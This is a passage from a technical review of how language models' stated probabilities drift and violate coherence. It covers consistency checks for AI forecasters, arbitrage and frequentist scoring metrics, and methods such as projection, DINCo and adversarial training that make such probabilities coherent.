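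Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly in one text, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

The researchers could shorten the drift by first asking the question several times in separate conversations and putting those answers into the prompt as "seeds". Without seeds, the answers did not become accurate as they settled. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when it answered once, but the most frequent answer in its unseeded sequences was right only 50% of the time.

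### Training models to update coherently

Kim and colleagues also removed the drift through training. In their method, the model generates several answers to a question, and its average prediction at an earlier position is compared with its average prediction at a later one. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, with the later prediction held fixed as the target, so the model learns to give immediately the probabilities it would otherwise reach after several answers. They prove that a low enough loss at every pair of positions makes the predictions approximately a martingale, but they train on only the first six positions.

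The training greatly reduced drift in both models. It also worked on two question sets outside the training data. The table shows its effect on Llama's accuracy and calibration error.

| Questions | Accuracy: single answer | Accuracy: trained, five seeds | Calibration error: single answer | Calibration error: trained, one seed | Calibration error: trained, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 10.7 points | 11.4 points | 6.7 points |
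| School science (AI2-ARC) | 80.5% | 80.5% | 12.5 points | 19.4 points | 8.5 points |
| Mixed subjects (TinyMMLU) | 61.2% | 62.2% | 24.6 points | 12.3 points | 15.7 points |

With five seeds, calibration improved on all three sets and accuracy barely fell, but with one seed, calibration became much worse on school science. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property does not guarantee calibration. Their loss function never compares a prediction with the correct answer, so it can stabilize a false belief as easily as a true one.

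Another approach is to train a language model on the outputs of a separate system that updates its probabilities better. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant that recommends flights to a simulated user. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, is told which one the user prefers, and updates its probabilities for what the user's preferences are. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and another on the user's actual choices.

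Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared these copies of Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The copy that learned from the Bayesian assistant chose the same flight as the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy that learned from the true choices. The untrained model's rate was close to the one third expected by chance.

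Imitating an assistant that is sometimes wrong works better than learning the right answers, probably because the user's choice in an early round depends on preferences that the model has had no chance to discover. The assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, so the model can learn from it what that evidence supports.

Measuring agreement with the assistant also favours the Bayesian-trained copy, because that copy was trained to imitate the assistant. The cases where the copies disagreed with the assistant are more informative. When the Bayesian-trained copy disagreed, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the other copy, the figures were 48% and 26%. Probes also recovered the assistant's credences about the user's preferences more accurately from the Bayesian-trained copy. Transferring that copy's internal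 representation of those credences into the other copy made the other copy's recommendations more like the assistant's, but still less like them than the Bayesian-trained copy's were.

The training seems to have changed how the model represents and uses evidence, at least in this task. The method requires someone to calculate the ideal answers first, which is easy when a simulated user always picks the best flight by a known formula. But there are no agreed likelihoods for a news report or a disputed scientific paper.

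## Coherence checks and how they score a violation

A coherence check tests whether a model's probabilities for related events fit together. It works even though nobody can say exactly how far a news report should move a probability. The tester writes questions with a known logical link, verifies the link, asks the model each question separately, and scores how far the answers are from being coherent.

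### Finding errors without knowing the outcome

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed coherence checks for AI systems whose answers people cannot grade, either because the system is better than any human or because the outcome has not happened yet. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so we can tell before the tournament that at least one of the numbers is wrong, though the check does not show which one.

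They first applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In 200,000 random positions without pawns, they rotated or mirrored the board, which cannot change who is winning. Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random sampling did. A random sample with a low violation rate can therefore miss many failures.

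Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5. On a check of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), the rates were 58.8% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5. They took this as a sign that complicated checks may keep exposing errors in better models. But they scored the Bayes check by the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to reach the limit of 0.2, while the negation check used the plain difference. The rates for the two checks are therefore not comparable, and later work looked for a common unit.

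### From a forecasting question to a set of answers

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the whole process:

1. They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write more from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these into linked questions. For example, it joined a question about a US law on AI in energy management and one about a Canadian AI policy into a question about whether both would happen before 2028.
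2. A language model rejected groups of questions that did not have the intended logical relation.
3. The forecaster answered each question in a separate request.
4. A program scored each group of answers.

Verification is necessary because forecasting questions come with detailed rules for deciding their answers. One Metaculus question asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, and its rules require an astronaut to leave the spacecraft. Suppose someone writes the negation as "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?" If astronauts land but stay inside, the answer to both questions is no. A sensible forecaster could therefore give the two questions probabilities that sum to less than 1.

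The questions have to be asked separately because a model that sees all the candidate answers together can make its probabilities coherent by simple arithmetic, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out. GPT-5 may have done this in the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues. Coherence achieved this way does not show what probability a model would give a user who asked only one of the questions.

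### Profit from a market maker that adjusts its prices

Paleka and colleagues score every check in the same unit by treating the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that changes its price as people trade. Someone who moves the price of a statement from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false, where a negative number is a loss. The moving price keeps the profit finite, whereas at fixed prices a bettor could repeat a winning set of bets forever.

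The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the linked questions. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" 0.6. The trader moves the price of A to p and the price of "not A" to 1 − p. The total profit is

ln(p/0.7) + ln(p/0.4) if A is true, and

ln((1 − p)/0.3) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if A is false.

Raising p increases the profit if A is true and reduces it if A is false, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. This happens at p = 0.555, where both are about 0.095. For any answers a and b to A and "not A", the same calculation gives

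−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a and b sum to 1, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 and the profit is 0. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of about 0.0001, and answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster whose probabilities for a Republican and a Democratic win in a presidential election add up to 110%.

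### Allowing for chance

The other score, the frequentist metric, compares a violation with the errors that a careful forecaster might make by chance. This hypothetical forecaster runs 400 new simulations of the future for each question and estimates the probability as the fraction in which the event happens. If the true probability is p, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.05 × √(p(1 − p)), which is 2.5 percentage points at 50% but only 0.5 points at 1%.

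For a negation pair, the metric is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)),

plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing the result by 0.05 gives the size of the violation in standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues count anything above 0.129, or 2.58 standard deviations, as a violation. The imaginary forecaster would exceed this about 1% of the time.

The table compares both metrics with the guaranteed profit per unit staked at fixed prices.

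| Answers for A and "not A" | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.095 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The totals in the top two rows are both 0.1 away from 1. But 0.89 for A implies an 11% chance of "not A", while the direct answer is 1%. If "not A" is a disaster, an 11% chance warrants very different precautions from a 1% chance, which is a good reason to score this pair as worse. This sensitivity becomes a problem at the extremes, because a forecaster who gives 100% to both A and "not A" gets an infinite score on the arbitrage metric, and a single such pair would swamp any average. The profit per unit staked for the same pair would be 0.5.

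### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For most models, each check used 200 groups of questions from forecasting sites and 300 from news articles. All the original questions had known outcomes, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores. The table shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores in two of the four combinations of metric and question source. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

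| Check | Requirement | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in other words | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.72 | 0.54 |
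| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| All checks | | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The other two combinations gave overall correlations of 0.62 and 0.66. The news result comes from only 12 forecasters, several of which are the same model with a different prompt, so its correlation of 0.49 could easily be due to chance. The correlations may also exist simply because better models are better at everything. Consistency did predict accuracy somewhat better than error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which the researchers found had correlations with the Brier scores of 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38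 for the news questions.

Some checks may be uninformative because they miss a common reason for poor forecasts, a shift of all answers towards 50%. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten checks. The forecaster fails "but", "conditional" and "double conditional", since 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5 or 0.5 × 0.5. These three have the strongest correlations with accuracy in the last column. Zhu and Griffiths call the "and-or" and "but" identities Z1 and Z3, and a shift towards 50% cancels in Z1 but not in Z3.

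The accuracy figures could be wrong too. Paleka et al. warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can leak into tests on past events in many ways and make a model look more accurate than it is. Consistency scores don't depend on outcomes, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues were also able to release 3,000 checks built from questions that will have answers by 2028.

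*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied these checks to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The average arbitrage score fell by 15% and the frequentist score by 4%, but the change varied greatly between checks. The arbitrage score for "and" fell from 0.016 to 0.004, while the score for negation rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

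### When models pass the easy checks

Simple checks may no longer separate the best systems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models gave consistent probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of implications within the same event, and most did very well. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that the company's forecasting agents, which search the web before they answer, rarely fail logical checks outright.

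FutureSearch looks for forecasts that are logically possible but implausible together. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These probabilities are coherent, but they imply about an 88% chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine. A language model reviews each agent's forecasts and changes those that don't fit together, and the score is the average change per question. Across nine agents, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.85. On 1,430 questions, the score separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

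This result is useful, but the score measures more than coherence, because the reviewing model has to use its own knowledge of the world to judge what is plausible. An agent may score badly because its forecasts contradict each other or because they contradict that knowledge. The second fault would predict inaccuracy even in a perfectly coherent agent.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Each of the ten checks tests one rule, whereas Andrews and Sarkar score a whole set of answers at once, against every rule that connects the questions. They list all the possible worlds and let a bettor choose a stake for each question, positive to buy a ticket at the model's price and negative to sell one. The sizes of the stakes may sum to at most 1. A linear program then finds the stakes that maximise the bettor's profit in the worst world for the bettor. By de Finetti's theorem, this maximum profit is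 zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

When the forecaster answers 0.7 and 0.6 and half the stake is on each ticket, the profit is 0.15, as in the first section. The nearest coherent answers are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.15 away from the forecaster's answer, and the profit always equals this distance.

Let d be the smallest number such that changing each answer by at most d can make the answers coherent. No bettor can guarantee a profit of more than d. At the nearest coherent prices, some distribution over worlds gives every set of bets an average profit of zero. The model's actual prices each differ from these by at most d, and the stakes sum to at most 1, so the average profit at the actual prices is at most d. The bettor therefore makes d or less in at least one world.

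A bettor can also always guarantee a profit of at least d. The lists whose answers are all within d of the model's answers form a box centred on the model's list (a square for two questions, a cube for three). The box just touches the coherent set, so a line or plane fits between them. The bettor's stakes are the coefficients of that line or plane, scaled so that their sizes sum to 1. With these stakes, moving from the centre of the box to the line or plane earns exactly d. Every world lies on it or beyond it, so the profit is at least d in every world.

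The profit of 0.15 and the 0.095 from the arbitrage metric measure different quantities. The first is what a bettor earns per unit staked at fixed prices, and the second is the total a bettor earns from a market maker that raises or lowers its prices during trading.

The profit per unit staked also shrinks when an error is spread over many questions. In the stock example from the first section, probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 should have added up to 0.8167 but fell short by 0.0334. The best bet puts a third of the stake on each of the three questions and earns 0.0111. Likewise, if ten exclusive cases each have a probability of at least 0.03 and the probabilities sum to 1.3, the profit is only 0.03, because lowering each probability by 0.03 is enough to bring the sum down to 1.

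### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to a model's forecasts of stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, but not the stock's name. The next return could fall into one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges give 14 events, one for every combination of ranges except none and all. The model estimated each event's probability in a new session, to four decimal places.

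Among the 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral's model, at least one probability typically had to change by 20 percentage points to make the 14 answers coherent. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but profit differed clearly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

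The hundredfold range in one measure is compatible with the narrow range in the other. Daily returns are almost unpredictable, so if they followed a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the exact frequency of every event would score about 0.205. Errors in the stated probabilities add only their squares to this score, so being wrong by 14 percentage points adds about 0.02, which equals the gap between the best and worst models. Part of the correlation is also automatic, as in Potash's study, because the best possible forecast is coherent. If the profit is 0.2, at least one answer must be 0.2 or more away from that forecast.

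GPT-OSS-120B was not perfectly coherent either. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Andrews and Sarkar used this model for their other experiments, so the following results may not hold for the other models.

Incoherence rose when the researchers added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply. Some rise was likely anyway, because extra questions give the bettor more bets to choose from. So they compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In the linked sets, the joint questions included every part of one event, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other sets, the joint questions were spread over different events, and no event had all its parts included. The bettor's profit was 0.001 higher on the linked sets for two stocks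 and 0.002 higher for two days. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the first is about half of the bettor's original profit against this model, and the second is about equal to it.

Asking about all 14 events in one request reduced the profit almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but incoherence increased when the two questions in a request were not so closely related. The model can evidently make its answers consistent when closely related questions appear together, but most users will ask one question at a time.

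Adding a summary of how often past returns fell into each range reduced incoherence. Adding instructions to count the returns in each range and then adjust the result by judgement increased it considerably, perhaps because the model adjusted differently each time. Adding the company's name increased it slightly, and adding a news headline increased it a lot.

### Irrelevant remarks

In the last experiment, the person asking for the forecast added a short personal note. Some notes raised the profit tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even notes mentioning a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee had statistically significant effects.

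Answers can become incoherent when many of them shift towards a number like 70%. If the shift raises both the probability that the return falls in a range and the probability that it does not, the two will sum to more than 1.

Being swayed by the gut feeling is less clearly irrational than being swayed by the battery's charge. The same remark accompanied every question, so in one session the person thought an event was 70% likely, and in another thought the same of its complement. A model that treats the remark as weak evidence has received different evidence in the two sessions, so its answers don't have to be coherent with each other. The battery's charge is never evidence about a stock, so its effect is an error.

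Andrews also points out that if prompts tell a model to answer as an optimistic investor in one request and a cautious regulator in another, it is unclear whether the answers should agree. He suggests keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions.

### What can distort a score

Rounding creates small violations in coherent forecasts, and the distance to the coherent set limits their size. Rounding to whole percentages moves each answer by at most half a percentage point, so it can create a profit of at most 0.005. With four decimals the limit is 0.00005, far below what Andrews and Sarkar found.

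Rounding can do more damage when an evaluator uses incoherence to prove miscalibration. The system described earlier answers 100% for rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, but always answers 50% for no rain. Kato considers a slight change, such as 50.1% for no rain on wet days and 49.9% on dry ones. Because the answers for no rain now differ between the two kinds of day, the system's answers can no longer all be calibrated. Whatever the weather turns out to be, the average calibration error of the two questions must be more than 25 percentage points. Rounding to whole percentages turns both answers back into 50%, so the evaluator can no longer prove this. To fix the problem, Kato limits how quickly a bettor's stake may change with the stated probability, which gives a smaller but stable lower bound on the error.

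Random variation also inflates scores. A violation is never negative, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a model's answers for A and "not A" sum to 1.1 in one run and 0.9 in the next, the profit is 0.05 both times, although the average answers are coherent. Averaging the answers before scoring removes some of this noise, and Potash's method for separating noise from persistent incoherence serves the same purpose. Noise explained little of the incoherence these studies found. When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large violations in their paraphrase check. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the stock questions the same way in all five runs.

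Answers near 0 or 1 can make a coherence test too easy to pass, as they did for the implication rule in the study by Matta and colleagues. The same problem arose when they checked whether a model's confidence in a two-step answer equalled the product of its confidence in the steps. Stated confidence was nearly always close to 1 and differed from the product by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 when confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of the answers alongside any coherence score.

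Faulty links between questions matter more as models improve. If 3% of the question pairs in a test lack the intended relation, this hardly affects the results for a model that fails half the pairs, but for a model that fails 4%, most of the apparent violations could be errors in the test. Fluri and colleagues checked the rewordings in their tests by hand and still warn that some may describe different events.

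The number of questions also affects scores. The profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate can rise but not fall when an evaluator adds a question, because the bettor can always ignore it. Models can therefore be compared only on the same list of questions. Kato limits each stake separately instead of limiting their sum, so the profit equals a weighted average of the changes needed to make the answers coherent. This score can fall when the list grows. If a forecaster gives 0.7 and 0.6 to an event and its negation, both methods give 0.15. If the evaluator then adds ten unrelated questions with no logical constraints, Andrews and Sarkar's score is still 0.15, but Kato's, with equal weights, falls to 0.025.

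Neither score is an estimate of calibration error. Kato gives an example with four equally common pairs of answers for an event and its negation: 0 and 0.5, 1 and 0.5, 0 and 0.75, and 1 and 0.25. On average these are about 19 percentage points from coherence. Ordinary calibration compares the probabilities given for each question with how often the outcome occurs, and the pairs prove only that the average calibration error is at least about 6 points. An evaluator also can't assign this error to one of the two questions, because some pattern of outcomes would make the answers about the event perfectly calibrated and leave all the error in the answers about its negation.

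## Methods for making incoherent probabilities coherent

A coherence check doesn't show which of a model's probabilities are wrong, so any repair requires choosing how much to change each one. Some methods adjust the probabilities a model has already given, some involve asking it further questions, and others train it to give more consistent answers.

### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

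Projection replaces incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" 0.6. The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.55 and 0.45. If A is true, the summed squared error falls from 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 to 0.405. If A is false, it falls from 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 to 0.605. The error falls by 0.045 either way, so the forecaster can reduce it without knowing whether A is true.

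The summed squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual world. Projection moves the forecast to the nearest point in the convex set of coherent forecasts, where the angle between the original forecast and any world is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance to every world therefore shrinks by at least the squared distance moved, which is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 here. It can shrink by more. For example, projection changes a forecast of 0.8 for snow and 0.3 for snow or rain to 0.55 for both, which reduces the error by 0.125 if it snows or stays dry and by 0.625 if it only rains.

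Predd and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2009, which Hess and Levine summarise. It covers every proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they state their true beliefs. Each rule has its own measure of distance, which is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for stating q when the true probability is p. The coherent forecast nearest to an incoherent one by this measure scores better in every possible world, by at least the distance between the two.

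Dragonevskiy notes that, for squared error, the argument works for any convex set that contains all the worlds. When the full coherent set is too complicated to compute, a program can project the probabilities onto the local polytope instead. The result may still be incoherent, but it scores better than the original in every world.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total squared error, so a single probability can get worse. If A is true, projection raises the squared error for A from 0.09 to about 0.20, but it lowers the error for "not A" by more. The total improvement can also be tiny. For answers of 0.50 and 0.51, it is only 0.00005.

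Projection can also increase the error if the list of possible worlds is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1 to "SpaceX will land people on Mars" and 0.7 to a badly worded negation, and both turn out false because the astronauts stay inside the spacecraft. If the list included only worlds where exactly one of the two statements is true, projection would have raised the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, and the total squared error from 0.50 to 0.68.

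The guarantee holds only for the scoring rule that defines the distance. The table shows three ways to correct the probabilities of three labels when exactly one label applies.

| | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Nearest by squared error | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Nearest by logarithmic score | 0.844 | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| Divided by the total | 0.789 | 0.175 | 0.035 |

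Projection by squared error subtracts the same amount from each number until one reaches zero, so here it gives the third label a probability of zero. If that label is correct, the logarithmic penalty, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, is infinite. Projection by the logarithmic score lowers the log-odds of all three labels by the same amount, which leaves the third with a small probability.

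A correction that isn't guaranteed to reduce the error can still be the better choice. Suppose the 0.7 for A comes from 90 observations and the 0.6 for "not A" from 10 others. Hess and Levine show how to find the coherent probabilities that make such data most likely. Here they are the pooled frequencies, 0.67 for A and 0.33 for "not A". If A is false, this pair has a larger error than the original one (0.90 against 0.65), but it is still the best estimate from the evidence, whereas plain projection treats the two original numbers as equally reliable.

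Dragonevskiy tested projection on a small Qwen model's answers to factual questions. Projection raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls, so the drop is consistent with the theorem. For example, if a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in another, projection changes both to 0.35. The total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.845, but the number of correct answers falls from one to none.

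### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Projection needs a list of possible answers, which an open question such as "When was this actor born?" doesn't include. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes DINCo, a method in which the model writes the rival answers itself.

DINCo is based on the idea that models are suggestible, meaning that a claim's appearance in the prompt raises their confidence in it. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. DINCo assumes that this effect multiplies the model's underlying confidence in every answer to a question by roughly the same factor. The underlying confidences should sum to 1, so the sum of the stated ones estimates the factor, and dividing by it removes the effect. Two candidate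 years at 60% each would both fall to 50%, and five would each fall to 20%.

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and generates several plausible alternatives.
2. It states its confidence in each answer separately.
3. A smaller model judges which answers imply or contradict each other. Alternatives that repeat one another share their weight, and those compatible with the main answer count for little or nothing.
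4. The program divides the confidence in the main answer by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller. It then averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main answer.

The last step combines the probability that a model generates an answer with the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. These often favor different answers. For Qwen3-8B, they favored the same answer on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

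Compared with the next best method, DINCo reduced calibration error by an average of 9.9 percentage points for four small open models on trivia, 9.2 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder factual questions, and 5.5 points for two of the small models on biographies. With 10 queries per question, it also did better than measuring agreement among samples did with 100, so the gain did not come simply from asking more often.

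The dominance theorem does not cover this kind of division. In the table of three labels, if the first label is correct, dividing by the total raises the squared error from 0.052 to 0.076. DINCo works because dividing by the total tends to lower confidence most on questions the model gets wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the total confidence across rival answers was higher on average for those questions. A model without this tendency might gain nothing.

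Rescaling one group of answers to sum to 1 also does little to make a model's probabilities follow other rules. When Potash rescaled the probabilities of the cases in the law of total probability, the average gap between a model's direct answer and the sum calculated from those cases shrank by at most about a quarter.

### Choosing one consistent set of answers

Sometimes a user needs a set of yes/no answers that could all be true together, such as the facts for an accident report. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* treats finding such a set as an optimisation problem. The language model scores each possible answer, and a solver finds the highest-scoring set that satisfies every logical rule.

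Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Ana and Ben voted differently", 0.8 to the same claim about Ben and Carl, and 0.7 to the one about Ana and Carl. The three claims can't all be true because there are only two ways to vote. The consistent set of answers with the highest product of scores accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. Without the consistency requirement, accepting all three would give the highest product, 0.504. The "coherence gap" is the difference between the natural logarithms of these two products, 0.85. It measures how far the scores of the best consistent answers fall below those of the best unconstrained answers.

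The solver also produces a certificate that another program can use to confirm that the answers satisfy the rules and, optionally, that no better set of answers exists. Finding the best set is NP-hard even for severely restricted problems, so large cases may take too long.

This method discards the model's uncertainty, because the "no" to the third claim looks as firm as the "yes" to the first. The paper also describes a probabilistic version, which keeps every consistent set of answers and rescales the sets' probabilities to sum to 1. If we treat the three scores as independent, this gives the claims coherent probabilities of about 0.85, 0.67 and 0.45.

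Both versions depend on translating each answer into logic correctly. The paper therefore proposes benchmarks made of pure symbols or tightly controlled English, where the translation is unambiguous. Ordinary questions are usually ambiguous, as the Mars example shows.

### Correcting forecasts with related questions

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects each forecast when a user requests it. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and asks the underlying model both. It then finds the coherent prices that the arbitrage metric uses to score the two answers, and reports the price for the original question as its forecast. If the model answers 0.7 to A and 0.6 to "not A", ArbitrageForecaster reports 0.555, as calculated earlier.

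The system can repeat the procedure on its own corrected forecasts. The table shows results after four rounds with GPT-4o mini on questions from news articles. The violations are arbitrage scores, and lower is better in every column.

| Rule used for correction | Violation of that rule | Average over ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
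| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence (law of total probability) | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the rules it used, but the improvement did not reliably extend to other rules or to accuracy. Correcting for negation more than doubled the violation of the rule for conditional probabilities, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. The expected-evidence version improved on all ten rules and had a slightly better Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had expected this broad improvement but do not consider the evidence for it clear.

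The dominance theorem doesn't apply to ArbitrageForecaster, so these results don't contradict it. The theorem guarantees a better total score over a group of questions, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the corrected answer to the first one. If A is true, moving its probability from 0.7 to 0.555 makes that answer worse, and the system discards the larger improvement on "not A". The system also corrects by the logarithmic score, while the researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score.

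The system also builds a new group for every question, so its corrected answers may still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a statement, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system combines the first two and reports about 0.55 for the original statement, then combines the last two and reports about 0.65 for the paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues prove that the violation disappears if repeated rounds settle on probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but they estimate that using all ten rules would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four.

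The difference between negation and paraphrase may come from the quality of the extra answers. Two wordings of a question should produce about equally good estimates, so averaging them removes some random error. If the model is worse at judging negated questions, averaging mixes a worse estimate into a better one.

### Training against a betting adversary

Correcting probabilities at query time requires asking extra questions and knowing which questions are linked. So does asking all the linked questions in one request. Training could remove these requirements, as constraint layers do for classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

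In September 2026, Dragonevskiy reported experiments that added a betting adversary to language model training. The first experiment used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the control runs, the model learned only to answer factual questions. In the other runs, the loss also included the profit that the best possible trader could make by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in the Russian and English formats described earlier.

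The trader's profit on negation pairs fell almost to zero, but in two of the four runs the model stopped giving informative answers. Some of these answers were close to 0.5, and both kinds of profit are zero if every answer is 0.5. Others were near 0 or 1 and agreed with each other, but had little relation to the truth.

A second experiment added a calibration term, 0.5 × (p − t)², where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This Brier penalty favors probabilities that match the facts. Dragonevskiy applied it only to statements with known answers, since 0.5 is a reasonable credence for many claims about invented people and places. In the table, the column without the calibration term comes from the first experiment and the rest from the second. "Chains" are questions that require combining several comparisons given in the prompt.

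| | Original model | Facts only | Facts and adversary | Facts, adversary and calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negation pairs (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Facts correct | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Chains correct | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

With the calibration term, eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one clearly got worse and one narrowly missed the standard. The main runs also gave the adversary less weight, but four runs with its original weight did equally well, so the lower weight does not explain the improvement. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also started saving the model every 200 steps and keeping the version that did best on separate test questions. This might explain part of the improvement, because it could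 hide a collapse late in training.

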